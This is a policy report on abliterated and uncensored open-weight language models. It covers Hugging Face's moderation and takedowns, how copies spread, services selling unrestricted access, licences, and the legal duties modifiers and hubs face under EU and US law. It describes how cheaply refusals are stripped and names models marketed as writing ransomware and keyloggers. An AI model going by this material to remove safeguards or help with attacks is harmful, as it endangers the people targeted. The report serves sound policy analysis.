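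Users have made few public reports. Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* counted 565 when the site had 774,384 public model and dataset repositories, or about one for every 1,370. Of the reports, 436 were about models and 129 were about datasets. Only 4% of participants in the discussions about models were affiliated with Hugging Face, and people outside the company closed most of the reports.

The company considers this a promising form of self-governance, and for small problems it probably is. In one case, a user pointed out that a repository lacked the "Not For All Audiences" label, and the owner apologised and added it. That worked because the owner was willing to fix the problem, but the maker of an uncensored model wants it to be uncensored, and so do most people who visit its page. Repository owners were also among the people outside the company who closed reports, so some may have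 closed complaints about their own uploads.

### What Hugging Face scans automatically

Hugging Face scans every file with an antivirus program each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. A second scanner, from the security company JFrog, checks model files for malicious code. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* mentions a third, from Protect AI, whose results users can see before they download a model.

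These scans protect the person who downloads the file. Some formats for storing weights can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, so an attacker could hide a virus in what looks like an ordinary model. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's own systems through a malicious dataset, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

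These scans look for dangerous code in a model's file but don't test the model's responses, so they can't detect whether someone has removed its refusals. A model that writes ransomware on request passes because the file itself contains no malicious code. Even when the antivirus program finds an infected file, the immediate result is a warning to users, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

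Testing how every upload behaves would take a lot of computing power, but Hugging Face could start with the most downloaded models labeled "abliterated" or "uncensored". Testing whether these models comply with harmful requests would only confirm the label, so it would be more useful to test what they can do.

### GPT-4chan

An early precedent is GPT-4chan, from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, made it by training the open model GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and abusive content. He used the model to run bots that posted on the board, and he uploaded its weights to Hugging Face.

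Hugging Face at first disabled only the feature for trying the model in a web browser and left the weights available. It blocked downloads too within days, after criticism from AI researchers. The 2023 newsletter later listed similar steps for high-risk models.

GPT-J was a base model, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove. People objected to what he had taught the model and how he had used it. The case shows that Hugging Face will block a text model without waiting for proof that someone else has misused it, but it set no clear precedent for models whose makers have only removed refusals.

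### The GLM-5.3 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

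The GLM-5.3 model that stayed up had a less explicit name and was gated. If these were the only models involved, the takedown would fit a narrow reading of the policy that allows removing a model's refusals but not advertising the model for attacks.

Other models that stayed up don't fit this explanation. One uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed that in tests it produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record typing. Stokel-Walker also found versions of DeepSeek V4.1 marketed for offensive use. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it removed one model and not the others.

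"Offensive" security includes authorised testing, so the company may have judged some of these models legitimate. It may also have acted only on the model someone complained about, or had a legal reason specific to that upload. Uploaders can't tell what the rule is without an explanation.

Hugging Face has faced this criticism before. It took down several models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. One of the company's co-founders said a Xi model was removed because making it for political purposes broke the terms of the software behind it, and because Hugging Face didn't allow impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

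### An account that disappeared

One of the largest distributors of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after 10a Labs collected its data in early March 2026. The account had posted 936 compressed copies, about 11% of those in the study, and appeared to choose models by looking for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs reports that the profile and its models "have been removed" but doesn't explain who removed them or why.

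No public statement establishes whether Hugging Face closed the account or the owner deleted it, although 10a Labs discuss the case alongside takedowns. The disappearance is poor evidence of a crackdown on uncensored models, because Hugging Face left the largest distributor alone. That distributor had posted 2,905 copies, and uncensored models made up 80% of its output, compared with 74% for the account that disappeared. The disappearance also had a limited effect on supply, because other accounts still had copies of many of the same models.

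### Image models used to make fake nudes

Hugging Face's record with image models suggests that a clearer rule on refusal removal might not change much by itself. Its policy already prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, yet journalists keep finding tools on the site for making such content.

Most such tools were first hosted elsewhere. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, mainly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users then posted more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*.

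Hugging Face removed some tools after press investigations in 2025. But in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools intended to make fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The tools were small add-on files for a model that people mainly use to generate pornography, and none had an age check. Most users identified in Transformer's earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their uploads were gone.

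The campaign group AI Forensics examined Spaces, small applications that people can use on Hugging Face's website. It monitored requests to widely used Spaces and to some it had created itself. According to its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any evidence of moderation. These figures describe the image tools it studied and can't be applied to Spaces in general, let alone to text models.

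Two days after that report, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked the company how a person could notify it that someone had used a tool on its site to make such images of them (Hassan, 2026). The ordinary reporting system is badly suited to this because a victim's report would start a public discussion on the tool's page. The European Commission also said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

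Image tools of this kind should be easier to moderate than uncensored text models, because the file name often identifies both the victim and the purpose, and the tool has few other uses. An abliterated text model has many uses and no particular victim. If Hugging Face has trouble enforcing its rules on the image tools, rewriting the rules for text models would do little good without more staff or automatic checks.

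### The company's reasons and its critics

Hugging Face argues that openness spreads power over AI among more people and lets outsiders find problems the developer missed. In the 2023 newsletter, it acknowledges that openness also reduces control over risk. It prefers intermediate measures, such as labels, gating and licences that restrict harmful uses, to an all-or-nothing choice between publishing a model and withholding it.

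Hugging Face also wants users and uploaders to settle most disputes themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). The announcement presents consent as the policy's core value and applies it to what users see on the site and to how models represent people's identities.

This may explain why the policy has a clear rule on fake nudes and none on refusal removal. A woman in a fake nude hasn't consented to the use of her image, and a label can help visitors avoid pictures they don't want to see. Consent is less helpful for judging a model that explains how to attack a hospital's computers, because the user consents to the answer and the model doesn't depict the hospital.

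The July 2026 break-in strengthened Hugging Face's case for hosting open-weight models, though not abliterated ones in particular. When commercial models refused to help, its staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He is concerned that open-weight models have become almost as good as the leading closed ones and are now available without guardrails to anyone, whatever their intentions. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, but Kurtz is pointing to a real change since 2023. Hugging Face set out its approach when downloadable models were much weaker, and it now applies the same light moderation to far more capable ones.

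A different criticism, from AI Forensics, is that Hugging Face not only stores tools for making sexual images without consent but also helps people compare and improve them. Similarly, the site's tags, download counts and trending lists help people find the most popular uncensored versions of text models. Hugging Face could stop promoting these models without deleting them, and its list of measures already includes lowering a model's visibility.

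### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had earlier turned down money from Nvidia to protect its independence. This time, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia because he thought Hugging Face needed more computing power, support and visibility. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

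In its announcement, Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform for models from every developer and won't require people to use Nvidia's chips. It also says its resources can help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, but gives no details. It doesn't mention content moderation or models with their refusals removed. Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the site open, because many people run open-weight models on its chips and it has published more than 500 of its own models there. However, a company of its size may also be more sensitive to political pressure over what it hosts.

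The sale had not led to any recorded change in the content policy by 21 October 2026, when ConductAtlas last captured it, so the October removal took place under the old rules. If Hugging Face adds a rule on refusal removal, it could take effect quickly, because the company treats users as having accepted a change if they keep using the site for ten days after it is posted.

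## What does removing a model from a hub achieve?

Deleting one uncensored model from Hugging Face usually achieves little, because other accounts may already have copied it and anyone can make a similar one from the official weights. Action against the few accounts that do most of the copying, or against the models that applications download by default, would affect more people. The best figures on a large removal come from a site for image models, where users reposted about a tenth of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

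### How copies spread

Taking a model down from a hub does not stop copies of it from working, because each copy is a complete model. A producer who has removed a model's refusals often posts it at full precision, in files too large for many home computers. Somebody else then converts it into smaller, quantised copies and posts them under another account. Those copies may also end up on Ollama, which is both a hub and a free program for running models at home.

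10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. At least 1,011 accounts had posted copies, but most of the accounts that produced originals had not. The researchers saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. Redistributors repackage whatever is public, and the largest one takes conversion requests in its public discussions, which number roughly 3,000.

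10a Labs concludes that removing models from their producers' accounts "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is convincing for popular models, but the number of copies varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's originals average fewer than two. Some originals presumably have no copies, and deleting one of those may take it out of circulation. About a quarter of producers also post copies themselves, so closing such an account would remove an original and some of its copies together.

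The original may also matter more to users than the number of copies suggests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that full-precision and 16-bit versions were the most downloaded, although more than half of the repositories were packaged for home computers. This casts doubt on 10a Labs's argument that developers can't use a model at scale until somebody has compressed and copied it. However, the study counted a model as full-precision whenever the uploader gave no sign of compression, so that category probably includes some compressed copies. If the finding is broadly right, deleting an original removes the version many people were downloading and leaves them with slightly less accurate ones.

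People can also remake a deleted model. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. In another study he cites, 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused.

Removing a small model from a hub is only a small obstacle to a determined person. Removing one of the largest models could be a bigger obstacle, because those cost far more to modify.

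### The accounts that do most of the copying

Three accounts had posted 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. The largest had 2,905, the second 936 and the third 364. The owner of the third describes himself as part of the largest account's team, so the three accounts may represent only two independent groups. Downloads are similarly concentrated.

Hugging Face could reach much of the supply by setting rules for a handful of accounts that convert models. It could ask them not to convert models with their refusals removed, or to keep any access conditions the producer set. 10a Labs points out that a change at the conversion stage would affect far more of the supply than similar action against producers.

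Closing the redistributors' accounts could remove many ordinary models along with the uncensored ones. The third-largest redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary. 10a Labs says uncensored models make up 6% of that account's output, but its 364 uncensored models are only 1.4% of 26,000. The 80% figure for the largest account may be too high for the same reason, so that account may also hold many ordinary models. A rule about individual conversions would avoid removing them.

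New redistributors might also replace the old ones. Sokhansanj describes a person who made many popular compressed copies of official and modified models, then became much less active. That person isn't among the five largest redistributors that 10a Labs lists for January 2024 to March 2026, when thousands of new copies appeared. Much of the conversion work is automated, so a newcomer doesn't need rare skills.

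The second-largest of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies of the account's models survive elsewhere. However, the researchers finished collecting data before it disappeared, and they don't report how many of the 936 models still have an equivalent.

The total supply of uncensored models doesn't seem to have shrunk. CBS News reports that in late September 2026 Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. That is more than twice the 10a Labs total for March, but the two organisations may have counted different things, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of growth.

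### What happened when Civitai deleted its models

Civitai's 2025 ban on image models of real people is a better test of what a large removal achieves. If the published counts are roughly right, about nine in ten of the deleted models did not reappear on Hugging Face.

The ban may have reduced use by less than nine tenths. Users had the most reason to save and repost popular models, so the surviving tenth may have accounted for a much larger share of downloads. Users may also have moved some of the other models to smaller sites or private collections.

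The result may also overstate what removal would achieve for text models, because uncensored text models are easier to replace. Someone who wants a deleted image model of a particular person has to find a saved copy or train a new one on that person's pictures, but someone looking for an uncensored Qwen model can choose from many others or repeat the edit on the official weights.

Still, the case shows that something is lost when models move to another site. The models that reappeared did so on the largest AI model hub, where anyone could find them, which shows why hubs need similar rules.

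### Why easy access matters more than the number of uploads

The applications on GitHub that use uncensored models depend on a small part of the supply. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use a single family of models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, which offers the family in its own registry, so a developer can add a model with almost no work. Only 109 applications use models from the producer whose 192 originals led to 1,800 copies.

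Ollama also appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications. The timing fits too, because the number of new applications was already growing before the automated abliteration tool raised uploads to between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026.

This is good evidence that the growth in applications didn't require a flood of uploads, but weaker evidence that Ollama's registry caused that growth. Developers may mention Ollama because they use its program, even if they got the model elsewhere. Interest in building AI applications of every kind may also have grown in 2025. The monthly application figures stop in late 2025, too early to show whether the later flood of uploads had an effect of its own.

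If the explanation is right, removing a model family from Ollama's registry would have a larger effect than deleting an obscure original from Hugging Face. Applications that fetch the model by name would stop working for new users until the developer switched to another model or source, and some of these projects are small and may have nobody maintaining them. People who already had the model could keep using it.

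### The rules on Ollama, ModelScope and GitHub

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to be at least 18 and to use the service lawfully. They also prohibit users from transmitting "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". Ollama could apply this rule to a model built to produce racist abuse, but the terms have no clause on uploaded models or on removing refusals. The only complaints procedure the terms describe is for copyright and trademarks.

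Ollama can suspend users for any reason if it gives notice, so, like Hugging Face, it wouldn't have to change its rules before acting against people who post uncensored models. It has been permissive so far, since its registry includes the most widely used uncensored family. Hugging Face's content policy is longer than Ollama's rules and covers more kinds of harm, but it doesn't mention refusal removal either.

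*Uncensored AI in the Wild* says in passing that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, but doesn't explain how. That would make ModelScope an unlikely place to re-upload models retrained to discuss subjects that the government censors. The effect on models that write malware or erotica is less clear. The study also describes ModelScope, Civitai and GitHub as much less widely used than Hugging Face for distributing language models.

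GitHub's main role is hosting software built around the models, including the applications that 10a Labs studied and the most popular tool for removing refusals. Even if Hugging Face deleted every uncensored model, people could still make new ones using the tool from GitHub and the official weights from the original developer. If GitHub deleted the tool, others could keep and repost its code, as they can with a deleted model.

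### Services that run the models

Some companies run uncensored models on their own servers and sell access. Such services were rare in October 2025, but there were several by 2026.

According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as uncensored ones. Its main uncensored text model costs $0.20 for each million tokens a customer sends, and a role-play version costs $0.50. Venice also sells access to a GLM model modified with the automated abliteration tool. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that use Venice's service or the model it commissioned, including at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT.

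Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration.ai as a Palo Alto startup, founded in 2025, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The company released its version of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, and customers can't download the weights. It says it abliterated the model itself, though *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that nobody can independently verify this.

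The service keeps a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. SC Media reports that the company is also working on preventing violence.

Other restrictions are up to the customer. The company's web page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, describes an optional control layer that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and sends a record of the decision to the customer's security software. A bank could use this layer to stop employees from sending private data to the model. The layer does little to protect the public from a customer who wants malware, because that customer has no reason to turn on a rule against malware.

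### Why a service is easier to supervise

According to Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, the company doesn't collect or have access to anything users process on their own machines. It may collect technical information, such as the app's version and the number of requests, which doesn't reveal what anyone asked. The policy has different terms for Ollama's cloud-hosted models, because prompts to them have to pass through the company's systems.

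The provider of a hosted service can run filters and account checks that a downloaded model lacks. It can also change the rules for every customer at once, which nobody can do for a model once people have the files.

But Abliteration.ai has chosen not to use some of these powers. For ordinary access, it stores only operational data, not prompts or answers, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It*. This protects security testers who send confidential material, but it could leave investigators without evidence after a crime. The company doesn't routinely verify identities either. It argues that identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers.

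The first part of this argument is partly right, because a passport doesn't reveal what someone plans to do with a model. But a person who has given their real name has more reason to worry about being caught, and a provider that knows its customers can stop a banned customer from opening another account.

Taking a hosted model offline is also more effective than taking down a download, provided the weights never left the company. If Abliteration.ai shut down its GLM-5.3 version, customers would lose that version immediately, although other people have posted abliterated versions of the same model. But the Mistral model that Venice commissioned would remain available if Venice stopped offering it, because other accounts have posted copies on Hugging Face.

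Supervising the services that run models could matter most for the largest models. Few people can afford the hardware for the full GLM-5.3, so most can only use it through a service or on rented machines. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley argues that obligations should extend along the supply chain to companies that run models for others. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Gizmodo, worries about a "grey market" he expects to emerge, in which companies sell versions of popular models without their safeguards.

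### Measures short of removal

Tech Against Terrorism wants restrictions on distributing modified models. Hugging Face replied that some of the organisation's recommendations could undermine open research, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*. The objection has some merit because researchers have counted and tested these models by collecting them from public repositories. If uploaders moved to private channels, their models would be harder for ordinary users to find but also harder to study.

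Gating keeps a model available but covers only one repository. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that third parties can repost a model without requiring a login, even if the original developer requires one, which lets people avoid having their downloads tracked. Gating an uncensored model would do little if the largest redistributor offered an open copy, so the hub would have to apply the same conditions to copies.

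A hub could also lower a model's position in search results. This would mostly affect people who are browsing, since anyone with a link could still download the model and existing applications would keep fetching it. The Ollama findings give some indirect support, since they suggest that developers prefer whatever is easiest to get, but they concern whether a model is in a convenient registry rather than where it ranks in search. Neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj measured how much gating or demotion reduces downloads.

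Labels would help people who want to avoid uncensored models, such as a company choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot, but they would also help people who are looking for such models. The redistributor whose account disappeared apparently chose what to copy by searching for words associated with uncensoring, so clearer labels might even have made its work easier. Combining labels with demotion would avoid some of this problem, as long as the hub didn't also let users filter searches by label.

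Tracing copies to their parent model would make the other measures more useful, because a hub could extend a gate or a label from an original to its copies. Lin and colleagues tested their program for identifying such copies, and it did well on models that were mostly openly labelled. They didn't measure whether tracing reduces anyone's access.

Tracing also depends on uploaders naming the parent model. Most of the entries 10a Labs couldn't trace were repackaged models with custom names and missing information. The share of untraceable entries would probably grow if naming a parent brought restrictions. Comparing files could catch exact duplicates, but quantisation changes the stored numbers, so a simple comparison would miss most of the relevant copies.

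Better tracing would protect downloaders too. In November 2026, Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reported that a security researcher named Düzgün had scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five uncensored models. One was presented as a compressed copy of an abliterated Qwen model. Its uploader posted it with dormant malware, then changed an accompanying template 12 days later so that the malware would run. The malware could steal saved passwords and record what people typed.

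Five infected models are very few among three million repositories, but the case shows the risk of downloading a model from an unfamiliar account. If a hub closed the accounts of well-known redistributors, some of their users might turn to unfamiliar ones. Removal works much better against malware, because deleting an infected file protects people who would have downloaded it later, even if clean copies of the same model stay online.

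## Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

Someone who commits a crime with the help of an uncensored model is responsible for it, just as they would be with any other tool. Responsibility is much less clear for the people who made the model available. No known law in the European Union, the United States or China prohibits removing a language model's refusals as such. The person who removes them may break the original developer's licence but will rarely acquire duties under the EU's AI Act. Original developers have more duties, though mainly for their most powerful models. Hubs generally have to act only once they know that hosted content is illegal.

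### What the licences allow

A model's licence sets the conditions for using, altering and sharing its weights. Many developers choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that allow almost anything, including commercial use. People who share a modified copy have to keep the copyright notices, and under Apache 2.0 they also have to mark the files they changed. Neither licence has a rule about safeguards, so both permit removing a model's refusals.

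Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma, which allow modified versions but prohibit certain uses, such as developing weapons, and prohibit getting around safety measures.

| Terms | Releases that use them | Conditions for sharing a modified copy | Rule on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Keep notices and mark changed files | None |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 | Keep the copyright notice | None |
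| Llama licence | Llama 3.2 and later | Put "Llama" in the name and follow Meta's use policy | No deliberate removal of safety measures |
| Gemma terms | Gemma 1 to 3 | Pass Google's use restrictions on to the next user | No attempts to circumvent safety filters |

Meta's rule fits abliteration well. Google's is easier to dispute, because an uploader could claim that a trained refusal isn't a filter. That argument might not help the uploader much, since the same clause also covers deliberately making the model behave in ways the policy prohibits.

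Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, so people are allowed to abliterate that model but probably not older Gemma models. This may be why Young released the modified Gemma 4 models from his comparison but withheld all five based on Gemma 2.

Chinese developers have mostly used permissive licences, and their models account for a growing share of derivatives. Licence restrictions on refusal removal therefore cover fewer of the newer models. But developers can change their terms with each version, so anyone modifying a model has to check the licence of that exact release.

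### Why licences are hard to enforce

No developer is publicly known to have sued an uploader for removing refusals. Llama and Gemma models make up about 40% of the collection that 10a Labs studied. Some derive from early Llama versions without the explicit rule on safety measures, but the number still online suggests that Meta and Google haven't made much effort to remove the rest.

The nearest precedent is from March 2023, when Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading leaked copies of its first LLaMA model, and GitHub took the tool down. Meta was objecting to unauthorised distribution, not to changes to the model, but it could send Hugging Face similar notices about derivatives that break the Llama licence.

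Such a notice depends on copyright protecting the weights. Courts haven't settled whether it does, and a serious argument against it is that an automated process, rather than a human author, produces the numbers. A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a third-party copy may never have seen the original terms.

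The developer would also have to find the uploader. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that some well-known distributors are publicly identifiable, while researchers have only partly identified others from indirect records. Even if the developer won a case against a hobbyist, it would probably recover little money.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act leaves open who is responsible after somebody modifies a model. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines it published in July 2025.

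Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the potential for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's main indicator of a significant difference is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

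A common estimate of training computation, in arithmetic operations, is:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³.

Retraining a small Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests took about an hour on a consumer graphics card. If the same job on Llama 3 8B took a whole day on a card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would use 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 28,000 times higher. Abliteration would also fall far short, because it typically needs only a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, according to Young.

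The result is the same for very large models. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours to abliterate GLM-5.3, including testing. If every GPU had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, which is fast for a data-centre GPU, the total would be 7.9 × 10²¹ operations.

The Commission has fallback thresholds for modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 420 times Anthropic's total. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, about four times Anthropic's total. The second margin is narrow because the fallback is the same for every model without systemic risk, however large, and because the calculation counts all of Anthropic's testing as training.

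### Is computing power the right measure?

Refusal removal can change what a model will do for its users without using much computation, so a threshold based on computation may miss it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this criticism and suggests that the threshold may be useful for retraining but perhaps not for other changes. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation research centre CERRE, also warns that computation may quickly become a poor indicator of risk.

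The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, and a change in systemic risk is enough to meet the underlying test. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who abliterates a very capable model has made a significant change, however little computation it took.

The same guidelines contain an argument against this. A developer can't avoid having its model classified as a systemic risk by pointing to its safeguards, because the classification depends on what the model can do. By that logic, removing the safeguards doesn't change the classification either. It may still make the model more dangerous, which is presumably what the critics care about.

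The European Commission seems unlikely to pursue such cases for now. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve.

Someone who uploads a model purely as a hobby can also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Posting the model for free doesn't automatically exempt them, since a commercial activity can include supplying a model without charge.

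Abliteration.ai couldn't easily make that argument, since it sells access to its modified GLM-5.3. But if the modification stayed below the computation threshold, the company wouldn't be the provider of a new general-purpose model either. When a company commissions a modified model and markets it under its own name, that company is normally responsible for the model, not the developer it hired. This would matter for Venice.ai, which commissioned its Mistral version, if a similar project exceeded the threshold.

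Modifiers can also take on legal duties because of what they build. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that someone who modifies a model into a high-risk AI system may become that system's provider. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. An employer that turned an abliterated model into a recruitment tool could therefore have substantial duties, even if the person who posted the general-purpose version had none.

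Companies also risk product liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable for defects as if it had made the product. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it too is aimed at companies rather than hobbyists.

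### What the EU expects of the original developer

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial methods, and assess and reduce the risks of its release and use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the weights are open. Providers of less powerful open models are exempt from several documentation duties if their licence meets the Commission's definition of free and open-source.

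That definition excludes Llama's licence, because Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The Commission does allow developers to place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. It is less clear whether a developer could prohibit users from removing a model's refusals and keep the exemption, since the Commission also expects everyone to be free to alter the model.

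The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as retraining attacks and jailbreaks, and to take account of how they release the model. A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk therefore can't reasonably test only the official version's refusals. The code doesn't prescribe the kind of pre-release abliteration test that Tech Against Terrorism wants.

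The Commission set the one-third threshold because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But refusal removal is a small, common modification that takes little compute, so the original developer would have trouble claiming that it was unforeseeable.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, demand changes, order a developer to recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop a company from distributing or hosting its model but wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

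These duties directly affect only a minority of uncensored models, because most derive from small models trained with far fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the Commission presumes systemic risk. Training Llama 3 8B, for example, took about a fourteenth of that number.

### What a hub must do after a notice

In the European Commission's example of how the EU AI Act applies, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't become a model's provider by hosting it. CERRE criticises the Act for barely considering model-hosting platforms, which could be important for monitoring risks and sharing information.

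Under the Digital Services Act, a host must give people an easy way to report content they think is illegal and must assess reports carefully and without undue delay. It isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. To stay protected once it does know, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. It has no general duty to search everything it stores.

A report counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A file that installs malware on the downloader's computer would be a fairly easy case. An abliterated model is harder, because possessing or sharing it usually isn't illegal in itself, even though it can help someone do illegal things. A report that a model answers questions about explosives would therefore not, alone, oblige Hugging Face to remove it.

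The company may still remove the model under its own policy, but it must then give the uploader a statement of reasons. When an "offensive cyber" version of GLM-5.3 disappeared in October 2026, the public received no explanation, but the uploader did if the company followed this rule. Hosts must also alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A message from a user planning an attack could trigger this duty, but an "uncensored" label alone is unlikely to.

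### People who use the models

The AI Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs an abliterated model at home to write fiction is outside its rules for users, but a company that uses one at work may be covered. Laws on fraud, hacking, threats and abuse apply in either case.

Whether a modifier shares responsibility for a user's crime depends on national law and often on what the modifier knew or intended. Labelling a general-purpose model "uncensored" is weak evidence that the modifier wanted to help with any particular crime. Advertising a model for ransomware, or advising a customer on how to use it against a victim, would be much stronger evidence.

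A victim might also sue the original developer for negligence, arguing that the developer knew how easily people remove refusals and released a dangerous model anyway. The developer would probably reply that the modifier and the criminal caused the harm. The disclaimers in the Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses wouldn't necessarily help the developer, because the victim never agreed to them. No court is known to have decided such a case about an uncensored language model.

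### The United States

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to develop a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Neither measure gives modifiers or hubs any duties. Agencies could learn from a review what an open-weight model can do, but the voluntary framework doesn't let them stop anyone from altering it later.

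California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework. The count includes operations from a developer's later modifications, but removing refusals would add almost none. Even Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 used only about 1/13,000 of the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers.

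These state laws therefore don't apply to an ordinary modifier, and they don't require hubs to check what they host. At the federal level, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from civil liability for what other people post, but not from federal criminal prosecution. Whether it covers downloadable weights is untested, since a model isn't quite like a forum post or a video.

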